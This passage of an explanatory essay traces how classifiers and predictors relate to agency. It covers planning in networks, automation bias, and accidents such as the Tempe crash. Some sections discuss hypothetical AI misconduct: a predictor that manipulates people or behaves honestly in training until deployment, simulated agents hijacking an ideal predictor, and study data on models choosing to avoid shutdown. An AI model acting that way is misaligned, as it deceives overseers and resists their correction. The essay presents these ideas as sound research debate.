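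The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A system that used its own estimates to choose the move most likely to win would not choose the lower-rated move. The network seems to contain both look-ahead and learned habits, and neither always determines its move.

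Even if the network did consistently favour winning moves, it would represent only effects on the board. Its inputs are piece positions and a few facts about the rules, so it has no information about the person reading its suggestion or the computer it runs on. It comes close to meeting all three conditions within a game, but does not meet the first outside one.

### Planning inside language models

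A language model's training text covers much more of the world, including how people react to what they read. The model's earlier output is also part of its input for each new token, which makes that output a form of memory. Each pass through the layers allows a limited amount of computation, but a long answer can involve thousands of passes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the probability of the final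 word. The same intervention had no effect at other points in the text.

The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. The poem results are good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but they give little indication of how often it plans anything else.

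Work on open models suggests that planning varies widely. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word later and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, which has 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" were active at that point. In cases where the model had correctly chosen "an", switching those features off made it less likely to do so. Smaller versions did worse on the task, and even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets.

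Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a model may not use the information a probe finds inside it. They studied rhyming couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. When they replaced this activity with activity from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of runs. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probe results alone would have suggested planning in all three models. Those two relied on the last word of the first line instead.

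Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, likewise found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. They also found that models keep some information about correct continuations without using it. More capable models may well plan further ahead, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with model size.

In all these experiments, the planned result is a piece of text. "Rabbit" is a suitable target because couplets in the training data rhyme, and nothing in the experiments indicates that the model chose the word for its effect on a reader. The experiments are therefore evidence that models can plan, and some evidence that they represent their own later outputs, but not evidence that they have preferences about the world.

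| | Scan classifier | Chess network | Large language predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents effects of its outputs | No sign of it | Later moves on the board | Some of its later words; its training text also describes how people react |
| Prefers some effects | No sign of it | Often favours winning lines, but habits can override them | Not shown by the planning experiments |
| Depth or memory to choose | One pass, no memory | One pass through 15 layers | One pass per token, with its earlier text as memory |

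For a large language predictor, then, most of the disagreement is about preference, and whether training on prediction alone could supply one.

### Whether a predictor would set up easier predictions

A 2022 LessWrong post argued that a sufficiently general predictor would become a consequentialist, meaning a system that considers a wide range of actions and picks those that best serve its objective. An instruction to predict a camera's input as accurately as possible, taken literally, would reward seizing the camera and feeding it a blank signal forever.

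Ordinary training doesn't seem to reward a predictor for manipulating people. Developers fit it to past data, which its answers cannot change. If nobody acts on those answers during training, manipulation cannot reduce the loss.

The post's author accepted this but thought the danger would come from how the system generalised. A powerful predictor makes thousands of small choices per second about what to attend to and compute next, and training has shaped these choices to improve its predictions. If the system later became able to take over more computers, or to influence people through its answers, it would naturally extend its habits by using these abilities to improve its predictions too. The author conceded that this did not necessarily follow and called it a default assumption.

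A commenter objected that the argument confuses the predictor's loss on a fixed set of data with its loss in a world that its own predictions have altered. For example, suppose a predictor answers two questions in a row, and an honest answer to each gives a loss of 0.5. A distorted answer to the first would give a loss of 0.7, but it would cause events that made the second question easy, with a loss of only 0.1.

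| | Honest first answer | Distorted first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the answer can change events | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Loss on fixed past data | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

Distorting the first answer helps only if that answer can influence the second question. When the training data is from the past, it cannot, so distorting the answer only makes the prediction worse, and gradient descent weakens whatever produced the distortion.

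The author replied that a capable consequentialist would recognise that it was in training and predict honestly until deployment. Its loss would match a harmless predictor's, so training would not favour the harmless one. The commenter answered that the same reasoning would allow a network that predicted well in training and then displayed a picture of a paperclip. Matching the training data does not make either system likely. Gradient descent would also have to pass through less capable versions, some of which would mistake training for deployment and distort an answer, and training would then correct them.

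The objection is convincing about what ordinary training rewards, but it does not rule out a preference that arises as a by-product and never affects the loss. Anyone who expects such a preference has to explain how it would arise, and the post's appeal to natural generalisation explains little. Training also gives the predictor practice in directing its computation but not events. The objection weakens if developers choose between predictors by how their deployed answers turn out, because those answers can then affect the data.

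### Agents inside the simplest explanations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stranger way for prediction to produce agents. His argument concerns an idealised predictor that uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. This predictor considers every computer program that could have generated the data so far and combines their predictions, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No real computer can carry out the full calculation.

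Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. A program that predicts the camera's input by simulating physics has to specify where the camera is and how it works, which takes many bits. Other programs are much shorter. A few simple rules can specify a rich world, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. Christiano argues that some short programs would simulate whole universes in which intelligent life evolved. The inhabitants might realise that someone could be using programs like theirs to make predictions. They could then make their universe output the data that such a predictor was likely to see, gain its trust with correct predictions, and change the output when an important decision depended on it.

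*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reduces the argument to three claims: many of the programs contain agents with preferences, those agents will try to influence the prior, and they will succeed. Christiano thought it plausible that such agents would start with a share of the total weight above one in a million or one in a billion. A share of one in a million is equivalent to about 20 bits of description, which he considered very little compared with the number of bits needed to describe a particular camera. The agents also have an advantage in choosing what to imitate, because they can concentrate on the data that matter most to someone's decisions.

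The main reply is that the inhabitants could not control what the predictor sees. A program's output is separate from the world it simulates, so the inhabitants cannot tell which events the program outputs or how it encodes them. For every program that encodes an event as 1, an equally short one encodes it as 0. Christiano suggests that the inhabitants could work out the simplest ways to read data from their universe and send signals through all of them. His critic answers that a program with a large weight is probably outputting something complicated, since a much shorter program could have produced anything simple. The inhabitants would then have to reshape large parts of their society without knowing the effect, and they would risk ending their own simulation, because one wrong prediction would eliminate their program.

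This reply makes precise manipulation look very difficult, though it depends on assumptions about what a simulated civilisation could infer. Either way, the argument does not apply well to trained networks. Gradient descent does not list all programs in order of length, and a network with a few dozen layers cannot simulate the history of a universe. The argument does show that accuracy and simplicity alone would not guarantee that an ideal predictor contained no agents. Any such agents would exist inside the predictor's hypotheses and would have preferences even if the predictor had none.

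### Predicting an agent and being one

Language models provide a more ordinary example of the same distinction. To continue a story about a con artist, a model has to predict what the con artist would say, so its text may be manipulative. Given a recipe to continue, the same model would write cooking instructions. Some researchers call such a model a simulator and the characters in its text simulated agents.

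*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes the risk that the model is itself a deceptive agent from the risk that it is an honest predictor whose output is unsafe even though it accurately reflects what some human would have written. Another risk arises when someone asks for text that a human is unlikely to have written, such as a solution to a problem no expert has solved. An accurate predictor might predict that the most likely author is a powerful AI system, possibly a hostile one, and write what that system would have written.

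Whether the preference belongs to the model or to a character it is playing matters for prevention, because a change of prompt can remove a character's preference, but the model's own should persist from one prompt to another. Someone who acts on the text could get equally bad results in either case. The boundary may also be unclear, because Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting a person might require a process much like human judgement, including motives. A model that played the same character in every conversation would be hard to distinguish from one with that character's goals.

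### Whether text about AI changes how a model behaves

Companies usually train language models to respond as one character, a helpful AI assistant. The models' training data also includes a lot of text about how AI systems might behave, from science fiction to research on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects the character.

The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

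Each version then answered 4,174 questions about what it would do as an AI assistant, choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many different goals. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left situations like those in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether the effect would spread to them.

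| Training text | Harmful choices, questions matched to documents | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Positive examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the documents had not covered. Negative examples had a small effect, limited to the situations in the documents. Some of the differences remained after the kind of further training that companies use to make assistants helpful and safe. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the version trained on ordinary text still made harmful choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI.

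Tice and colleagues describe what they changed as an "alignment prior", the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when it plays a particular character. This is a more cautious claim than that the documents gave the model a goal. Each test was a single choice between two written options, and a model can choose as an AI in its training documents would have chosen, even if it doesn't prefer the result. The models were too weak to be tested on pursuing an aim over many steps. Training was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run with different random starting parameters.

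After the further training, the version first trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the version first trained on ordinary text. This result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea of an implanted goal. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

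## How a score becomes a decision, and an error becomes a harm

From here on, I assume that the network has no motivations. The hospital still has to decide how to act on the network's scores, such as the 0.035 for a tumour.

### The threshold rule

The hospital can make two mistakes. It can order a second scan for a patient who has no tumour, which is a false alarm, or it can send home a patient who has one, which is a miss. Let c_false and c_miss be the costs of these mistakes, count correct decisions as costing nothing, and let p be the probability of a tumour. Ordering the scan is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_false. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of p × c_miss. The scan is the cheaper choice when

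(1 − p) × c_false < p × c_miss

and rearranging this gives the threshold rule:

act when p > c_false ÷ (c_false + c_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a missed tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the patient with a score of 0.035 gets a second scan. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the same patient goes home without one, even though the network's parameters have not changed.

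People therefore supply the values when they choose how bad to consider each kind of mistake, often without saying so. Software that picks the more probable of two labels has a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. If false alarms are four times as bad as misses, as in an example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the threshold should be 0.8. A manager who raises a threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 because staff are tired of alerts is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, even if nobody discussed the effect on patients. The two mistakes may also affect different people, since the hospital pays for the extra scan after a false alarm and the patient suffers from a missed tumour.

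### Rare events and false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose it examines one million cases, of which 100 are real. It catches 99 per cent of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not real | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
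| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, about 1 per cent. The classifier is right in 99 per cent of all cases, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99 per cent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether either is useful. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000.

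Whether a 1 per cent chance justifies acting depends on the action. By the threshold rule, each alarm is worth having someone check if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as an unnecessary check. Few people would accept the same odds as grounds for an arrest.

Published error rates can hide this difference if they are calculated from the wrong total. Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition in 2026 and reported that it scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The police gave the incorrect-alert rate as 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned. What matters to an officer who has just received an alert is the share of alerts that were incorrect, which was 3.8 per cent. That is still far better than in the example above, though neither figure measures how many wanted people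 the system missed.

### When a good probability goes bad

The threshold rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. For example, about 20 per cent of the cases to which a classifier gives a probability of 0.2 should turn out to be real. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores which only rank cases are not enough. A classifier could rank patients correctly by risk but overstate every risk tenfold, and a threshold of 0.09 would then select people whose true chance of a tumour was as low as 0.009.

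A classifier can also lose its calibration when it is used somewhere other than where its developers checked it. Suppose it was calibrated at a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 10 had a tumour, then used in a screening programme where only 1 person in 100 has one. At the clinic, the odds of a tumour before the scan were 1 to 9. A score of 0.5 means even odds, so scans with that score must be nine times as common among patients with tumours as among those without. In the screening programme, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99, and multiplying by nine gives 1 to 11. The classifier still gives these scans a score of 0.5, but the true probability of a tumour is now 1 in 12, or about 0.083.

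This is a mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a network was trained on and the cases it is used on. It is mild because tumours still look the same and only their frequency has changed. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the scores or move the threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains.

No such formula exists if the images themselves change, for example because the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to treat children. Softmax makes the three probabilities add up to one for any image, including a photograph of a bicycle, so the output may not show that the input is unfamiliar. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed thresholds cannot guarantee an error rate when probabilities are overconfident, and criticises traditional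 methods for forcing a label onto every case. The classifier can instead abstain and pass doubtful cases to a person, which helps if the person judges them independently.

### Whether a person catches the error

People often fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest estimate of the bias's size. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

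| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced readers got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared ratings made with good and bad advice, so part of the gap may come from the good advice helping. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

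A newer radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, measured accuracy before and after participants saw the AI's output. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. If those effects stayed constant, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent for students. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still help overall. But the average can hide a loss where it matters most, as students became 3.4 points less accurate on the examinations that showed disease.

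*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that visual or written explanations of AI recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. AI advice can also affect a doctor without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, some kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

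### A test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its label for her and never settled on "pedestrian".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
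|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as standing still or travelling with the traffic.

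The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car covered about 60 feet during the delay. By then it could not avoid the pedestrian, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

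The delay was a decision rule outside the classifier. It accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the assumption that the human operator would catch the misses. The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber had stopped using a second operator, and it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

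A better label might have saved the woman, but so might a rule that slowed the car whenever it could not tell what an object was. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. By simple arithmetic, braking within the software's own limits would have stopped it in about 140 feet.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS, an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency, flagged 53,633 cases as benefit fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to decisions made by the computer system. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight.

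Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency then began to review about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

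In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged a worker's quarterly wages. Averaging could produce a false accusation. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the rest. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have been earning while claiming to be out of work. An employee who checked the accusation against the same averages would see no discrepancy.

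The official figures suggest that the main fault was this wage calculation, which did not require a trained network. The case is relevant here because a flag from the computer was treated as a finding of fraud. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015.

### A gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars had arrived (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). Omnilert, the software the school district used to search camera images for weapons, had sent an alert about him at 7.04 that evening.

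The human check worked. Three trained reviewers looked at the alert and cancelled it within two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). But the software had also sent the alert, for information only, to other people, including the school's principal. At 7.17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local station, and police arrived six minutes later.

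The state's inspector general for education found that the principal had been enlarging the image on a phone and did not notice the cancellation message, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The inspector's report also said that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. These figures resemble the base-rate example, so it is important that someone confirms an alert before it reaches the police. At Kenwood, a second route to the police bypassed that confirmation.

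### Why copies fail together

A hospital can guard against mistakes by having two radiologists read each scan. If each misses 10 per cent of tumours and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1 per cent. Two copies of the scan classifier would return the same numbers for the same scan, so if one missed 10 per cent of tumours, the other would miss the same ones.

The effect is larger across many institutions. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious diagnostic failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals fail in a typical year, and their neighbours can take their patients. If the failures come from a classifier that all 1,000 share, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and every hospital fails in the remaining year. The long-run average is still 10 failures a year, but in the bad year no neighbours are left to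 help. When the Tempe crash happened, Uber's other Volvos of that model ran the same software, so any of them would probably have lost track of the woman in the same way. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every copy.

A machine and the people who are supposed to check it can also make correlated errors. In 2025, investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, used facial recognition software on surveillance footage of a man selling a stolen car. The software returned Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, as an "85 percent match". That figure measured how alike the two faces looked, not the probability that Richardson was the seller. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the only other identification method on record was a photo lineup shown to the witness and his brother. Richardson,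 whose time cards showed that he had been at work, spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained the problem with such lineups in a lawsuit about another arrest in the area. Facial recognition selects people because they resemble the suspect, so a witness is also likely to mistake an innocent person it selects for the suspect. The match and the witness's identification are therefore not independent evidence, because both come from the same resemblance.

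### The false missile alarm of 1983

None of these cases comes near a catastrophe. A false alarm in a Soviet bunker shows what it would take for a recognition error to cause one. On the night of 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

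The system did a classifier's job, sorting sensor readings into launches and everything else, though it was not a neural network. A rare alignment of satellite, cloud and sun produced readings its designers had not prepared it for. Base rates also supported Petrov's judgement. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, the system never missed one, and it gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would then be real. If launching in error is as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the probability of a real attack must exceed 50 per cent to justify launching.

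How close the incident came to war is uncertain, because Petrov could not order a launch and his commanders might have waited for other evidence. Still, it shows that a recognition system with no motivations could contribute to a catastrophe if a wrong output leads to an irreversible action and there is little time or independent evidence to correct it. Many copies of a system failing at once in essential services might also contribute to one, though a precedent is harder to find.

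More accurate recognition does not remove this danger and may make one part of it worse, because people trust a system with a good record. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build that trust. An officer whose warning system had been right for twenty years might have believed a false alarm from it.

### Whether these are ordinary safety problems

An engineer could reply that these problems are familiar and so are their remedies. Factories, aircraft and power stations also have sensors that fail, alarms that people ignore and parts that share a defect. Engineers manage these with backup systems, independent checks, limits on where a device may operate and investigations after accidents. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changed and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.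 It also put a second operator back in the car. The classifier did not resist these changes, and a system with no preference about outcomes has no reason to.

The reply correctly identifies the kind of problem, and it is a good reason not to call a faulty classifier rebellious. But familiar remedies help only if people use them. Jacksonville's sheriff had said in 2025, about the earlier arrest, that a facial recognition hit alone would not justify an arrest, yet Richardson still went to jail. By mid-2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 after false matches. Easily available records could have cleared some of them. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that bank records showed Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, shopping in Tennessee at the time.

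Courts can also push police to corroborate face matches before making arrests. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque after a face match. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges in his complaint that the police department's policy already treated face matches only as leads.

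The engineer's remedies also work best when each output leads to one decision that someone can inspect. They are harder to apply when a system's decisions change the data it later learns from, or when each output helps determine the next input and errors can compound over many steps.

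## How a network that classifies actions becomes an agent

A classifier's labels can be actions. For example, a network could take in images from a car's front camera and return probabilities for "left", "straight" and "right". It would have the same kinds of layers, softmax and cross-entropy loss as the scan classifier. If a motor then turns the steering wheel according to the most probable label, the network is also a policy, because it maps the car's observations to its actions. Calling a network a classifier describes the form of its function and doesn't limit how its outputs are used.

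The motor also creates a feedback loop, because each steering label moves the car and the car's new position determines the next picture. By contrast, one patient's scores have no effect on the next patient's scan.

### Copying an expert

The simplest way to train such a network is behavioural cloning. Engineers record an expert at work, pair each observation with the action the expert took, and train a classifier to predict the action. They then put the classifier in the expert's place and carry out whatever it predicts.

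Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a network trained on recordings of a good driver can still drive badly. Most statistical learning assumes that a system's earlier outputs do not affect the examples it meets later. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few pictures taken from the verge. One steering error can put the car there, where the network has had almost no training, so further errors become more likely.

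Suppose that at each step of the drive, the network has the same chance e of making a mistake in situations the expert would have met. It then completes all T steps without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^T. For e = 1 per cent and T = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

The cost of a mistake depends on what happens next. If the car always recovers at once, the expected number of mistakes is e × T, which is 1 in this example. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step t spoils all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most e, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

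e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

which grows roughly with the square of T. Ross and colleagues state the limit as e × T² and cite problems in which the growth really is quadratic.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps | Expected mistakes, instant recovery | Expected mistakes, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

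The exact values in the last column are lower than the formula's because a car can make only one first mistake. At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train the network on the expert's recordings. They then let the network drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add these answers to the data, retrain the network and repeat. The data soon include situations on the verge and how the expert would get off it. With DAgger, the expected loss from mistakes grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover quickly from a wrong turn. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

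DAgger requires letting the network make mistakes and having an expert label them. It still trains the network only to match the expert, so the loss does not depend on whether the car reaches its destination.

Later work found that quadratic growth is less common than the worst case suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that ordinary behavioural cloning with cross-entropy loss can achieve linear growth. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the network can represent the expert's policy, and that the network uses the same parameters at every step. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the copy did not fall further behind the expert on longer runs once the researchers adjusted the rewards for length.

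Real networks often cannot represent the expert exactly, for instance because a human driver remembers a road sign that the camera no longer shows. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with the length of the sequence. They also prove that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can entirely avoid this.

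### A next-word predictor with tools

Rohatgi and colleagues treat next-word prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The people who wrote the training text are the experts, and each token is an action. Normally the action only adds to a piece of text, but a short scaffold (ordinary code around the network) can give it other effects:

1. The scaffold sends the text so far to the network, which returns a probability for every possible next token.
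2. The scaffold picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.
3. If the text now ends with a complete command in an agreed format, such as a search of the hospital's records, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The scaffold repeats these steps until the network produces a token that means "stop".

Suppose the hospital prompts the system to book a second scan for every patient with a tumour score above 0.02. The network produces a command that lists these patients, then a booking command for each. If a clinic is full, the error message is added to the text. A likely continuation is an attempt to book at another clinic, because that is what a competent clerk would do. Unlike the scan classifier, this system can respond to a setback, although its network still only classifies text by what comes next.

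The loop also allows errors to build up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same simple model as above, in which a system with accuracy p at each step completes t steps with probability p^t. Its chance of success falls to one half after about ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single answers, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long. A predictor that seems only slightly better may therefore make a much more capable agent.

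To test whether real models follow this pattern, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Of the seven open models in this test, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

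Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the simple model does not predict. The researchers suspected that the models were reacting to their own mistakes, so they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. A network trained to produce text consistent with what came before tends to follow a record full of errors with more errors, much as the steering network gets worse once the vehicle is on the roadside verge. Larger models had the same problem. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided it, and the best of those available in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

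### Strong chess without search

A chess program shows more precisely how a classifier and a loop combine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible moves, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and trained a network with 270 million parameters to put each pair of position and move into the right bin.

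The network is therefore a classifier with 128 labels, and it never chooses a move. Ordinary code calls it once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position. If the network gives half its probability to a bin near 60 per cent and half to one near 70, the code scores the move at about 65. The code then plays the move with the highest score. The program does not explicitly search through sequences of moves.

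In fast games on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap arises because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because other programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The program also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the positions had appeared in training, so memorised answers cannot explain the result.

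Engines that search are still stronger. Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent of the same puzzles. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that it had a rating of 3652 on a computer chess list from April 2026, though that list uses a different scale. The new program also depends on earlier search, because Stockfish's search produced the labels.

Within chess, the complete program fits the definition of an agent because it chooses moves for their predicted effects. Neither the network nor the code that picks the highest score does this alone. The network has no preference between a bin near 90 per cent and one near 10, and the code contains no information about which positions are good.

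The program's main weakness shows that it lacks a preference. Stockfish had labelled every position with a forced win as 100 per cent, whether the win would take three moves or thirty. In a winning position, many moves therefore fall into the top bin, and the program chooses among them almost at random. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters passed over a checkmate in three moves and played towards one in five. Because these programs have no memory of earlier moves, they can switch from one winning plan to another until they draw or even lose. The researchers had to add a rule that lets Stockfish choose when the five best moves all score above 99 per cent.

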